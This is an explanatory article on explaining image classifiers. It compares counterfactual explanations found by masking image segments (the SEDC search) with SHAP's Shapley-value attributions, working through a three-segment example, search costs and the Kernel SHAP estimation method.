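# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers by segment masking, compared with SHAP attributions

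## Asking a classifier about an image with parts hidden

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "warplane" or "tennis ball". Most are neural networks with millions of parameters learned from labelled photographs, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a particular photograph got its label. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore devised ways to explain single classifications without reading the parameters, and several of these work by hiding parts of the image. One approach looks for a counterfactual explanation, meaning parts of the image without which the classifier would have chosen a different class. Another, SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), divides the score of the class among the parts, as contributions to a sum.

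Both methods rely on a classifier returning a score for each class as well as a label. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a typical classifier, which takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a thousand numbers, one for each class in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The last step, a function called softmax, makes the numbers positive and makes them add up to one, so people commonly read them as probabilities. These numbers are the class scores, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Among a thousand classes, the highest score may be only 0.3. Because the scores add up to one, lowering one of them raises at least one other. With only two classes, the predicted class is the one whose score exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

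### Segments and the masked score

An image of that size has 50,176 pixels, and a single pixel means little to a person. Explanation methods therefore often keep or hide whole segments, also called superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels, usually of similar colour. A segment can match a part of an object, such as an ear or a wheel, but it often covers half an ear and some of the wall behind it.

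Masking a segment means replacing its pixels with other content, called the fill, so that the classifier no longer receives the original. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, represents an image as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per segment, where 1 leaves the segment unchanged and 0 greys it out. Each string produces an image that the classifier can score like any other. Researchers call methods that only require submitting images and reading the scores model-agnostic, since they work without owning the classifier or seeing inside it.

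Some notation will save words later. Let N be the set of all segments of an image, and let S be any selection from them. Keep the segments in S visible and mask the rest. The masked score is then

v(S) = the classifier's score for a given class when only the segments in S are visible.

The given class is normally the one the classifier predicts for the original image, though one can track another class's score in the same way. The score of the original image is v(N), and the score with every segment replaced by fill is v(∅). An image with n segments has 2ⁿ possible selections of segments to keep visible. Three segments give eight selections, but thirty give more than a billion, so practical methods have to search or sample rather than score them all.

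The value of v can change with where the segments are drawn and what they are filled with, though the notation shows neither choice. Accounts of LIME differ on the fill. Ribeiro and colleagues grey a segment out, whereas *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes LIME as filling it with the average of the neighbouring pixels. Some labels cannot be explained by the presence or absence of particular regions, however the segments are drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the tone covers the whole picture.

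### Why this class, and how much from each part

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the network's output at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, they drew two maps from these outputs. The first shows the probability of "pomeranian" for each position of the square, which drops sharply where the square covers the dog's face. The second shows the most probable label, which is "pomeranian" for most positions but "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball in view.

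The map of labels helps explain why the classifier chose this class rather than another, while the map of probabilities helps show how much each part of the image contributed to the score. These are easily confused, but they differ because the class depends on the score only through a comparison. In a two-class problem, hiding a region could lower the "cat" score from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the class, whereas a much smaller drop, from 0.51 to 0.49, would change it.

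In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) base their case for counterfactual explanations on this difference. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan, and the applicant learns that income and loan amount carried the most weight. The applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would have been enough to get the loan, whether both would have had to change, or whether even changing both would have been insufficient. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not fault weighting methods for this, because those methods were not designed to explain decisions. Conversely, an applicant who learns only that a higher income would have reversed the refusal does not know how far the other facts in the application pushed the score up or down.

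Both questions can use the same masked images. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it studies, and how it summarises each feature's influence. SHAP studies the score and summarises each segment's influence by its Shapley value, which is the segment's average effect on the score over all orders in which the segments could be revealed. A search for a class change studies the predicted class and returns a set of segments without numbers. Covert and colleagues also observe that removing something to see what difference it makes is counterfactual reasoning, of the sort that John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. SHAP is counterfactual in that broad sense, but the rest of this discussion follows the narrower usage, in which a "counterfactual explanation" has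 to involve a change of class.

### From missing words to missing segments

The method of explaining a classification by what would have to be removed to change it was first used on text. Martens and Provost described it in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, a journal paper that grew out of their 2011 working paper *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. They considered advertisers who did not want their brands to appear beside pornography or hate speech. Advertising firms used classifiers to screen web pages and had to be able to say why a page had failed. A list of word weights was of little use because the vocabulary ran from tens of thousands of words to millions. Martens and Provost instead proposed giving a minimal set of words such that deleting all of them changes the class. For one page, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Without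 these six words, the page was no longer classified as adult. "Welcome" is probably in the set because the front pages of such sites often welcome visitors before asking them to confirm their age.

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, carried the definition over to images, with segments in the place of words. An evidence counterfactual is a set E that meets three conditions:

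1. E consists of segments of the image.
2. Masking all of E changes the predicted class.
3. Masking any smaller part of E leaves the predicted class unchanged.

A set that meets the third condition is irreducible. Without that condition, masking nearly the whole image would count as an explanation whenever it changed the class. S is the set of visible segments and E is the set of masked ones, so masking E gives the score v(N \ E), where N \ E is all segments except those in E. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the second condition means that v(N \ E) is at most 0.5, and the third means that v(N \ E′) stays above 0.5 for every E′ made up of some but not all of the segments in E. One image can have several irreducible sets of different sizes, and Martens and Provost treat finding a smallest set as a separate goal. The next section describes SEDC, the search algorithm that Vermeire and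 Martens adapted for images.

Applying the method to image segments instead of words introduces two problems. Deleting a word sets its count to zero, which is what the classifier would have received if the word had never been written. No pixel value does the same for a segment, because a black or grey patch is also image content. Martens and Provost could also rely on a default: a page counted as harmless unless its words gave evidence to the contrary, and they explained only departures from that default. A classifier with a thousand ImageNet classes has no default class, and some class will still score highest when the entire image is masked.

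The evidence counterfactual is a set of segments, distinct from the altered image that results from masking them. In Vermeire and Martens's first example, the classifier labels a photograph "warplane". The segments that their search removes are the evidence counterfactual. The remaining picture is the counterfactual image, which the classifier labels "wing". Usage varies in the field. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues treat the altered image itself as the explanation, for instance a portrait that changes from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair darkens or a beard appears. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) describes a method that swaps segments for their counterparts in a second, generated image, and it uses "image-counterfactual" for the resulting picture. Showing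 the new picture makes sense for a change such as darker hair, which readers need to see. When a method only removes content, the list of removed segments provides the explanation, and the masked picture is more or less a by-product.

### Changes too small to see

Changing a classifier's answer is not hard, and that is a difficulty for anyone who wants to build explanations on it. An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered image, that deceives the classifier into a wrong answer, often through changes that people cannot see. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that a single optimisation problem yields both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Given an image x, find the image x′ that minimises

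d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y).

The first term measures how far x′ is from x, and the second measures how far the classifier's output f(x′) is from the desired output y. The weight λ sets the balance between them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which brought counterfactual explanations into the debate over European data protection law, therefore calls an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". With images, counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations are hard to distinguish in practice. According to *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025), the standard searches follow the classifier's gradients and tend to end in adversarial examples.

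Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in principle. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning, since people have words for an income or a loan but not for a pattern of pixel values. Freiesleben responds with a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. It still has counterfactuals, since near an image of a 3 there will be some image of a 9, which the classifier correctly calls a 9. But it has no adversarial examples, because no altered image can fool it. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. A lesser difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

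The argument settles the conceptual question, but segment masking can still cause misclassifications. If half of a cat's face is blurred, the classifier may label the image "dog" where any person still sees a cat. Freiesleben expects such errors with images because photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and the classes lie far apart in it. An input that is close to the original but falls in another class is therefore probably of a kind that was absent from the classifier's training data. Masking does make the change visible to people. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes adversarial work on images, which aims for a change that nobody perceives, from counterfactual work, which aims for few changes. The review notes an exception, the adversarial attack that alters only a single pixel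 and is therefore also sparse. Vermeire and Martens rule out such cases because, they argue, a change too small to see cannot serve as an explanation. A method that must mask whole segments will not normally produce such a change.

A visible change can still be an unsound explanation. Bender and colleagues warn that, even among realistic images, the smallest change that alters the class may exploit a local quirk of the classifier that is a poor guide to its general behavior. Masked images are often unrealistic as well. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) points out that filling the hidden parts with blur or noise produces inputs far from the training data.

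### An example with three segments

The calculations in later sections use an invented example in which an image has three segments, A, B and C. The classifier has two classes, "cat" and "not cat", and predicts "cat" when the cat score exceeds 0.5. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use similar examples, with three yes-or-no features and a threshold, because with so few features one can list every combination.

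| Visible segments S | Cat score v(S) | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | not cat |
| A | 0.48 | not cat |
| B | 0.48 | not cat |
| C | 0.22 | not cat |
| A and B | 0.48 | not cat |
| A and C | 0.68 | cat |
| B and C | 0.68 | cat |
| A, B and C | 0.68 | cat |

A and B are redundant. Showing either one raises the score by 0.46, and showing the other as well adds nothing, as might happen if they were the cat's two ears and one ear were enough for the classifier. Philosophers call this kind of redundancy overdetermination. Showing C adds 0.20 whatever else is visible.

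## Finding the segments whose removal changes the class

A reader can find an evidence counterfactual in the eight-row table above by looking for a row labelled "not cat" that hides as little as possible, but the table for a real photograph would be far too long for this. SEDC, the search that Vermeire and Martens adapted for images, checks only a tiny share of the rows. Their variant SEDC-T searches for a change to a class the user chooses.

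### The case for explaining the decision

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Vermeire and Martens take this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that people find it easier to think about such a contrast than to trace all the causes of an event. For a photograph labelled "chihuahua", the causes would include the fur, the eyes and other features common to small dogs. Most of these don't explain why the classifier did not answer "French bulldog", because the two breeds share them. Martens and Provost draw on older research into decision systems, which found that people want explanations when, among other occasions, an output looks wrong to them. Somebody surprised by a label has usually expected a different one, and so already has a contrast in mind when asking for an explanation.

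A counterfactual explanation should also include no more segments than it takes to change the class. A ranking of segments by importance has no natural cutoff, so users have to decide whether to look at the top two or the top ten. Even for a linear classifier, whose word weights anyone can read, Martens and Provost would list only as many of the highest-weighted words as it takes to change the class, rather than a fixed number such as ten. In Vermeire and Martens's image benchmark, removing the top segments in a SHAP ranking often didn't change the class.

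They also used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to make heat maps, which colour each pixel by its importance for one class. For their photograph of a chihuahua, the maps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and even "tennis ball" looked almost alike, so a reader could not tell from them why the classifier chose "chihuahua". One photograph and one method prove little about importance scores in general, but the example illustrates how the same regions can matter to several classes at once. When they do, knowing that a region matters does not explain why the classifier chose one class over another.

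Anyone with access to the classifier can easily check a claimed class change by masking the proposed segments, submitting the picture and seeing whether the label changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that causes are easier to establish inside a computer system than in nature, since one can change the input and watch the output. The result of this check applies only to the classifier. If masking a nose changes the label from "chihuahua" to "French bulldog", it does not follow that noses are what distinguishes the breeds in reality.

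The argument is weaker when people act on the score itself. For example, a clinic that reads scans in order of tumour score may have no threshold, and so no change of class to explain.

### What the search has to find

The conditions for an evidence counterfactual E fit on two lines, for any number of classes, if c(S) stands for the class that the classifier predicts when only the segments in S are visible:

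c(N \ E) ≠ c(N), and

c(N \ E′) = c(N) for every proper subset E′ of E,

where a proper subset leaves out at least one member of E. The second line states irreducibility. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the same two conditions to concepts instead of segments, and calls a set that need only meet the first a "weak" contrastive explanation.

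Strictly, checking that E is irreducible requires a query for every nonempty proper subset of E, which means 2ᵏ − 2 queries for a set of k segments. Uncovering one segment at a time and checking that the original class comes back each time would be enough if masking more segments could only push the classifier further from that class. But with a fixed fill, masking a second segment may restore the original class after masking the first had changed it, perhaps because the second segment was evidence for the rival class.

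### SEDC, one step at a time

The search needs the image, its division into segments, a fill, and a classifier that returns scores. It runs as follows:

1. Mask each segment on its own. Record the resulting class and how far the score of the original class has fallen.
2. If any single segment changes the class, stop. Otherwise, put all the single segments in a queue.
3. Take out of the queue the set whose masking caused the largest fall.
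4. Add each remaining segment to that set in turn, and score the image with the enlarged set masked.
5. If any enlarged set changes the class, stop. Otherwise, put the enlarged sets in the queue and go back to step 3.

When several sets change the class in the same round, the search picks the one with the largest fall in the original class's score.

This is a best-first search. Sets of different sizes share the queue, so the search may leave a set of three segments and go back to a pair that now looks more promising. It must delete each set from the queue as it expands it, since otherwise it could keep choosing the same set. Vermeire and Martens call this deletion "pruning". Martens and Provost's version for documents continues after its first answer, for a fixed number of rounds (30 in their pseudocode). They use "pruning" to mean skipping any set that contains an answer already found.

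On the three-segment cat image, SEDC needs only three queries. Masking A or B alone leaves the score at 0.68. Masking C lowers it to 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5, so the search returns C and stops. It never masks A and B together, which would have lowered the score to 0.22 and also changed the class. Since masking either segment alone does not change the class, the pair meets the definition of an evidence counterfactual as well as C does. The version for documents would have found both counterfactuals, because it would have gone on to expand A after recording C.

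### How many queries a photograph takes

Vermeire and Martens tested the search with MobileNet V2, a network from Google that chooses among 1,001 classes. Their main example is the chihuahua photograph, which has 37 segments and an answer consisting of two. The search must first mask all 37 segments singly. It then expands the best one with each of the other 36, so it scores at least 37 + 36 = 73 masked images. With five segments in the answer the minimum would be 37 + 36 + 35 + 34 + 33 = 175. In general, an answer of k segments out of n takes at least

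n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1)

queries. The actual number is higher whenever the search goes back to a smaller set and expands that as well.

The alternative is to try all single segments, then all pairs, then all triples, and so on. Martens and Provost describe this complete search and reject it for all but the shortest documents. An image with 37 segments has 666 pairs, which a computer can score easily, but 510,415 sets of up to five segments. SEDC can reach a five-segment answer with 175 queries only because it skips nearly all of these sets.

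The search's running time depends on how much evidence the image contains for its class. On 100 photographs of cats, Vermeire and Martens measured an average of 2.79 seconds on a laptop, with a standard deviation of 4.64 seconds, so some photographs took far longer than the rest. According to Vermeire and Martens, the slow ones typically have plentiful evidence scattered across the picture, and the search has to hide many segments before the class changes.

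### Choosing the class to change to

SEDC accepts any class other than the original, so with more than two classes it may find one that isn't of interest. SEDC-T therefore takes a target class as an extra input. It ranks the sets in the queue by the target's score minus the original class's score. It stops only when the target has the highest score, and puts sets that lead to a third class back in the queue. If several sets reach the target in the same round, it chooses the one that raises the target's score most.

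Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.60 for "chihuahua" and 0.20 for "French bulldog". Masking one segment changes these scores to 0.40 and 0.10, with the remainder spread thinly over many classes. Masking another changes them to 0.50 and 0.35. SEDC would expand the first segment because masking it lowers the "chihuahua" score more. SEDC-T would expand the second because the "French bulldog" score minus the "chihuahua" score is then −0.15, compared with −0.30 for the first. In a two-class problem, both searches make the same choices because any decrease in one class's score is an equal increase in the other's.

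For the real chihuahua, Vermeire and Martens ran plain SEDC and filled masked segments with the mean colour of the image. Masking two segments near the nose changed the predicted class to "French bulldog". A person would probably have pointed to the eyes, but Vermeire and Martens suggest that the two breeds differ more in their noses. They then gave SEDC-T a photograph of a French bulldog with "chihuahua" as the target, and it also selected the nose. This agreement makes their explanation more plausible, though masking the nose with a flat colour also hides it, and the classifier may associate a missing nose with the flat, dark face of a bulldog.

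Their photograph of a man in military uniform shows how much the choice of segments can depend on the target class. This time they filled the removed segments with a blur.

| Target class | Segments in the answer | Resulting class |
|---|---|---|
| any other class | name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie, neck | mask |
| suit | name tag, medal ribbons, buttons | suit |
| bow tie | medal ribbons, button | bow tie |

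The last two answers make sense. A uniform without its name tag, ribbons and buttons looks much like a suit, and the bow tie has to stay visible for the classifier to predict "bow tie". The first answer is less useful, because few people would ask why a man in uniform is not a mask, and the neck is part of that answer only because the search happened to end there. For an image with many possible classes, SEDC-T with a sensible target therefore seems the better choice, if the user has one in mind. Vermeire and Martens chose these images as illustrations, and they acknowledge that studies with people are still needed to test whether such answers help.

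### Why the search can miss a smaller set

Martens and Provost prove that, for linear models, SEDC always finds a smallest possible set of parts whose removal changes the class. A linear model's score is a constant plus a fixed weight for each visible part. Removing a part subtracts its weight, whatever else is visible, so the search removes the heaviest part first, then the next heaviest, and so on. If it needs k parts to reach the threshold, then removing the k − 1 heaviest was not enough. No other k − 1 parts weigh more together, so no smaller set could have worked. A smallest set is also irreducible, because any proper subset that changed the class would be smaller still. The proof also covers scores passed through an order-preserving function, such as the logistic function, but it does not extend to problems with many classes, where the decision can depend on several models at once.

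In a neural network, the effect of masking a segment depends on which others are visible, so SEDC can return a segment that isn't needed. This happens in the cat example with the threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.3 and the scores unchanged. No single segment now changes the class, because masking A or B leaves the score at 0.68 and masking C leaves it at 0.48. SEDC expands C, which caused the largest fall, but also masking either A or B keeps the score at 0.48. The search then masks all three segments, the score drops to 0.02, and SEDC returns A, B and C. Masking only A and B would have lowered the score to 0.22, which is also below 0.3. That set is the only correct answer, and the only one of the seven possible sets that SEDC didn't try. The search included C because it was the only segment that lowered the score when masked alone.

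Vermeire and Martens looked for such failures in their 100 photographs of cats by testing the subsets of each answer. The answer was irreducible in 96 cases, and a smaller set sufficed in two. The check did not finish within 15 seconds for the last two, whose answers had 16 and 23 segments. Excluding single segments, which SEDC had already tested, these answers had 65,518 and 8,388,583 subsets to try. They conclude that the check is optional because it takes so long and so seldom finds a smaller set.

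The test does not fully support that conclusion. An answer of one segment is irreducible by definition. An answer of two segments, such as the chihuahua's nose, must also be irreducible, and no smaller answer can exist, because SEDC would have stopped earlier if removing any single segment had changed the class. Only answers of three or more segments can fail, so the 2 percent rate may include many answers that could not have failed. The rate also comes from photographs of a single kind of animal and may not hold for other subjects. For answers of moderate size, the check takes little computation, and anyone who wants to call an answer irreducible should run it.

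The check removes unnecessary segments from an explanation, but it cannot find a smaller explanation that uses different segments. In their work on documents, Martens and Provost tried a second repair, which replaced two words of an explanation with one new word, three with two, and so on up to five. It shortened fewer than 1 percent of the explanations, each by one word, and could take two hours for a single explanation, so they dropped it. They also never saw an explanation with an unnecessary word in their documents, so words may interact less than the parts of an animal's face.

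### Several answers, or none

A decision often has more than one valid counterfactual. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a credit card payment that a fraud system flags because it was made abroad and in a casino. The system would have let the payment through if it had been made in the cardholder's own country or for one of the cardholder's usual purchases. Both facts explain the flag, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose choosing which to report by ranking the candidates by what matters in the setting. A bank might prefer to mention the location because it is easier to discuss with a customer.

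SEDC's stopping rule determines this choice. It tries small sets first and stops at the first success, which in the cat example favours C. Ranking by the fall in score would favour A and B, whose masking leaves 0.22 instead of 0.48. Showing both answers would be more informative than showing either alone, because together they give the classifier's whole rule for this image, which is to output "cat" when C and at least one of A and B are unmasked. With a real photograph, however, the full list may be very long, and much of a counterfactual's appeal is its brevity. For documents, Martens and Provost also consider searching for all answers, or for as many as possible in a given time.

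The search can also fail because no set of segments changes the class, which can happen when the classifier gives the fill itself the original class. SEDC has no built-in stopping point in that case, so Vermeire and Martens recommend limiting the time or the number of rounds. Failure is more likely when the search has a target class. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "desktop computer", they masked everything except the computer mouse, and the classifier labelled the result "fly" instead of "mouse".

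The search may also reach its limits before finding an answer that exists. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, ran SEDC on 13 collections of texts and records of behaviour, such as the films a person had watched, with a limit of 50 rounds and 30 features per answer. On average, it found answers for 99.3 percent of cases with linear models but only 88.7 percent with nonlinear models. For some of the nonlinear models, removing any single feature left the score unchanged, so SEDC had to pick a feature at random. The redundant segments A and B would cause the same problem in an image where no other segment affected the score.

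On one of the 13 data sets, records of activity from the photo site Flickr, SEDC and two rival searches each explained the same 28.67 percent of the nonlinear model's decisions. The records had about three active features on average, so 50 rounds should have been enough to try nearly every combination. For the remaining decisions, there was probably no set of features whose removal would change the class.

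### Faster and exact searches

The other two methods in that comparison rank the features by the weight LIME or SHAP gives them, then remove them from the highest down until the class changes. For nonlinear models, they found explanations for 92.7 percent of cases with LIME's weights and 90.6 percent with SHAP's, somewhat more than SEDC. SEDC was usually faster, with a median below one second on every collection, but its running time grew with the number of features in the explanation, while theirs hardly did. On the nonlinear Facebook model, SEDC's explanations averaged 8.3 features, against 3.6 and 4.1 for the other two. Ramon and colleagues tested no images, but Vermeire and Martens had also suggested using importance rankings to speed up their search. Such rankings would be a natural choice for images where SEDC has already run many rounds without success.

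A search can also begin with large regions and refine them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX, which first divides an image into four parts and masks them in every combination. It gives each part a degree of responsibility for the class, based on which combinations preserve the class, and divides the responsible parts further. Repeating this from different random divisions produces a ranking of pixels, which ReX uses to select a set of pixels as its explanation. This set must keep the class when shown alone and change it when removed, a stricter condition than SEDC's. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the number of starting divisions. Like SEDC, ReX needs only the classifier's outputs.

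Exact methods give the guarantee that SEDC lacks, but they solve a different problem. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) look for a set of pixels that can be changed to alter the class while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. The method needs no fill because the pixels in the set may take any values within that distance. Irreducibility is also much easier to check. A pixel that is free to change may also keep its old value, so adding pixels to a set that can change the class never stops it from doing so. It follows that if no single pixel can be removed from the set, no group of pixels can be removed either.

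The method checks whether a set works with a verifier, a program that can prove whether any permitted change alters the class. The basic search orders the pixels, then uses binary search to find the shortest run from the start that allows a class change when its pixels are free to vary. The last pixel of that run must be in the answer, and all later pixels can stay fixed. The search keeps that pixel free and repeats with the earlier ones. If there are m pixels and the largest possible answer contains k of them, this takes on the order of k log m calls to the verifier, whereas testing the pixels one by one takes m calls.

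However, each call is slow. Izza and Marques-Silva tested five small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. Halving alone failed to finish within four hours on every image for three of the networks. A parallel version with 60 processor cores finished every test, with average times from 18 seconds to almost 16 minutes. For the slowest network, which reads 784-pixel images of digits, the average answer contained 572 pixels. None of those pixels is superfluous, but a set that covers most of the picture gives a person little idea where to look. The class changes behind such answers are adversarial examples by construction, and they need not be visible to a person.

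Later work has made the proofs faster. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) processes pixels in batches, reuses work from earlier proofs and finds class changes sooner with adversarial attacks. It reports counterfactuals for networks with hundreds of thousands of activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) instead restricts the classifier to models whose score is a sum of separate networks, and shows how to find provably smallest contrastive sets when these networks interact only sparsely. All these guarantees require access to the classifier's internals, which users of a commercial service do not have. With segments and a fixed fill, these users can still get a modest guarantee by brute force. For example, scoring the chihuahua photograph with each of its 703 single segments and pairs removed would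 prove whether removing at most two segments can change the class.

Izza and Marques-Silva's method can also find many counterfactuals for the same image. After each one, a solver for logical formulas picks a combination of fixed and free pixels whose result does not follow from the earlier counterfactuals, and the verifier tests it. For two of the networks, they collected 100 counterfactuals per image and calculated the share that include each pixel. These shares are importance scores, but they measure how often a pixel takes part in a class change rather than how much it adds to the class score.

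## Dividing the class score among segments with SHAP

SHAP gives each segment a signed amount of the class score, positive if showing the segment tends to raise the score and negative if it tends to lower it. The amounts add up to v(N) − v(∅), where v(N) is the score of the original image and v(∅), the baseline, is the score with every segment masked. In the three-segment cat image, A and B get 0.23 each and C gets 0.20. These add up to 0.66, the original score of 0.68 minus the baseline of 0.02.

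### Why divide the score

SHAP always produces an answer because it requires only a score. Even for the Flickr decisions that SEDC could not explain, it can show which features raised the score and by how much. It also suits the clinic that reads scans in order of tumour score, because a radiologist can see which regions account for a high score.

The amounts can also be negative, which shows evidence against a class. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) explained a network that scores faces for attributes such as brown hair. For a person with black hair, the network's "brown hair" score was negative, and so were the amounts for the regions responsible. An evidence counterfactual normally leaves out segments that count against the class, because masking them would raise the class score and make the class harder to change.

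SHAP also assigns credit to redundant evidence. In the cat image, segments A and B account for 0.46 of the 0.66, but SEDC's explanation, C, leaves them out. Masking segments only one at a time would make both seem irrelevant.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. They asked 30 people to divide a patient's sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 for a patient with only one of the symptoms, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. SHAP gives each symptom 1, the average of the 5 points it adds if counted first and the 3 it takes away if counted second. In another task, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where only the best result determined the profit. SHAP gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with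 the other methods tested, including LIME. However, both tasks asked people to divide credit, so the results are better evidence for how SHAP divides a score than for explaining a classification by dividing its score.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

The amounts are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. For an image, all segments start masked and are revealed one at a time. A segment's Shapley value is the change in score when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The cat image has six orders. A adds 0.46 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.23. B also averages 0.23, and C adds 0.20 in every order.

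The formula groups together the orders in which the same segments come before segment i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the amount for segment i, n is the number of segments and |S| is the number of segments in S. The sum covers every selection S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before i, and the second is the change in score when i joins S. For A, the selections ∅, {B}, {C} and {B, C} have shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes in score are 0.46, 0, 0.46 and 0. Multiplying each change by its share and adding the results again gives 0.23.

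People who favour Shapley values usually defend them by their axioms, the conditions that a fair division should meet:

- Efficiency: the amounts add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two segments that have the same effect whatever else is visible get the same amount.
- Null player: a segment that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if one score is the sum of two others, each segment's amount for it is the sum of its amounts for those two. Multiplying a score by a constant multiplies the amounts by the same constant.

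Only one division meets all four conditions, and finding it for the cat image doesn't require listing the orders. The cat score above the baseline is the sum of two simpler scores, 0.46 whenever A or B is visible and 0.20 whenever C is visible. A and B split the 0.46 equally because they are interchangeable and C never affects it. C gets all of the 0.20. By linearity, the two divisions can be added, which gives 0.23 to A, 0.23 to B and 0.20 to C.

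Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from slightly different conditions. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency, and "missingness" gives zero to features absent from the original input. Their third condition, "consistency", compares two classifiers. If a segment adds at least as much to the score in the second classifier as in the first, whichever other segments are visible, it must receive at least as large an amount in the second.

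These proofs apply only once v is fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness result leaves the choice of v open and that this choice affects the attributions. Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S) as the classifier's expected output given the visible features, which would mean averaging the output over the plausible contents of the hidden part of the photograph. Replacing the hidden part with its average value is equivalent only if the features are independent and the model is linear. Neither condition holds for a neural network that classifies photographs, where the colour of one patch helps predict the colour of the next. The axioms therefore guarantee that the masked images' scores are divided fairly, but not that those images were a sensible way to represent missing content.

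### Estimating the values with Kernel SHAP

The chihuahua photograph, with its 37 segments, has more than 137 billion possible selections, so the exact formula is out of reach. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the Shapley values together by fitting a linear model to a sample of masked images:

1. Draw a sample of selections S and mask the remaining segments in each.
2. Submit the masked images to the classifier and record v(S).
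3. Give each selection a weight that depends on s, the number of visible segments.
4. Find the constant φ₀ and the amounts φᵢ for which φ₀ plus the amounts of the visible segments comes closest to v(S), by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors.

The weight is

π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of selections with s visible segments. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n. In practice, the fit treats those two cases as constraints, so φ₀ must equal v(∅) and the amounts must add up to v(N) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and with all selections included, the fitted amounts are exactly the Shapley values.

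The weights are largest for selections that show or hide only a few segments. With 37 segments, a selection with one visible or one hidden segment has a weight of about 0.027, while a selection with 18 visible segments has a weight of about six trillionths. But there are so many selections with 18 visible segments that their total weight is about a tenth of the total for the 37 selections with one visible segment.

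For the cat image, all six partial selections have the same weight, 1/3, and the fit again gives 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20. Even a correct fit can predict some scores poorly. With A and C visible, for example, the linear model predicts 0.02 + 0.23 + 0.20 = 0.45, but the classifier's score is 0.68. Shapley values are only guaranteed to reproduce the scores of the whole image and the baseline. For partial selections, their predictions can differ from the classifier's scores when the segments' contributions overlap.

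Lundberg and Lee used two decision trees to compare Kernel SHAP with the older approach of sampling feature orders. One tree had 10 features, and the other used only three of its 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries for similar accuracy. Its estimates still depend on which selections are drawn, so they can change from run to run.

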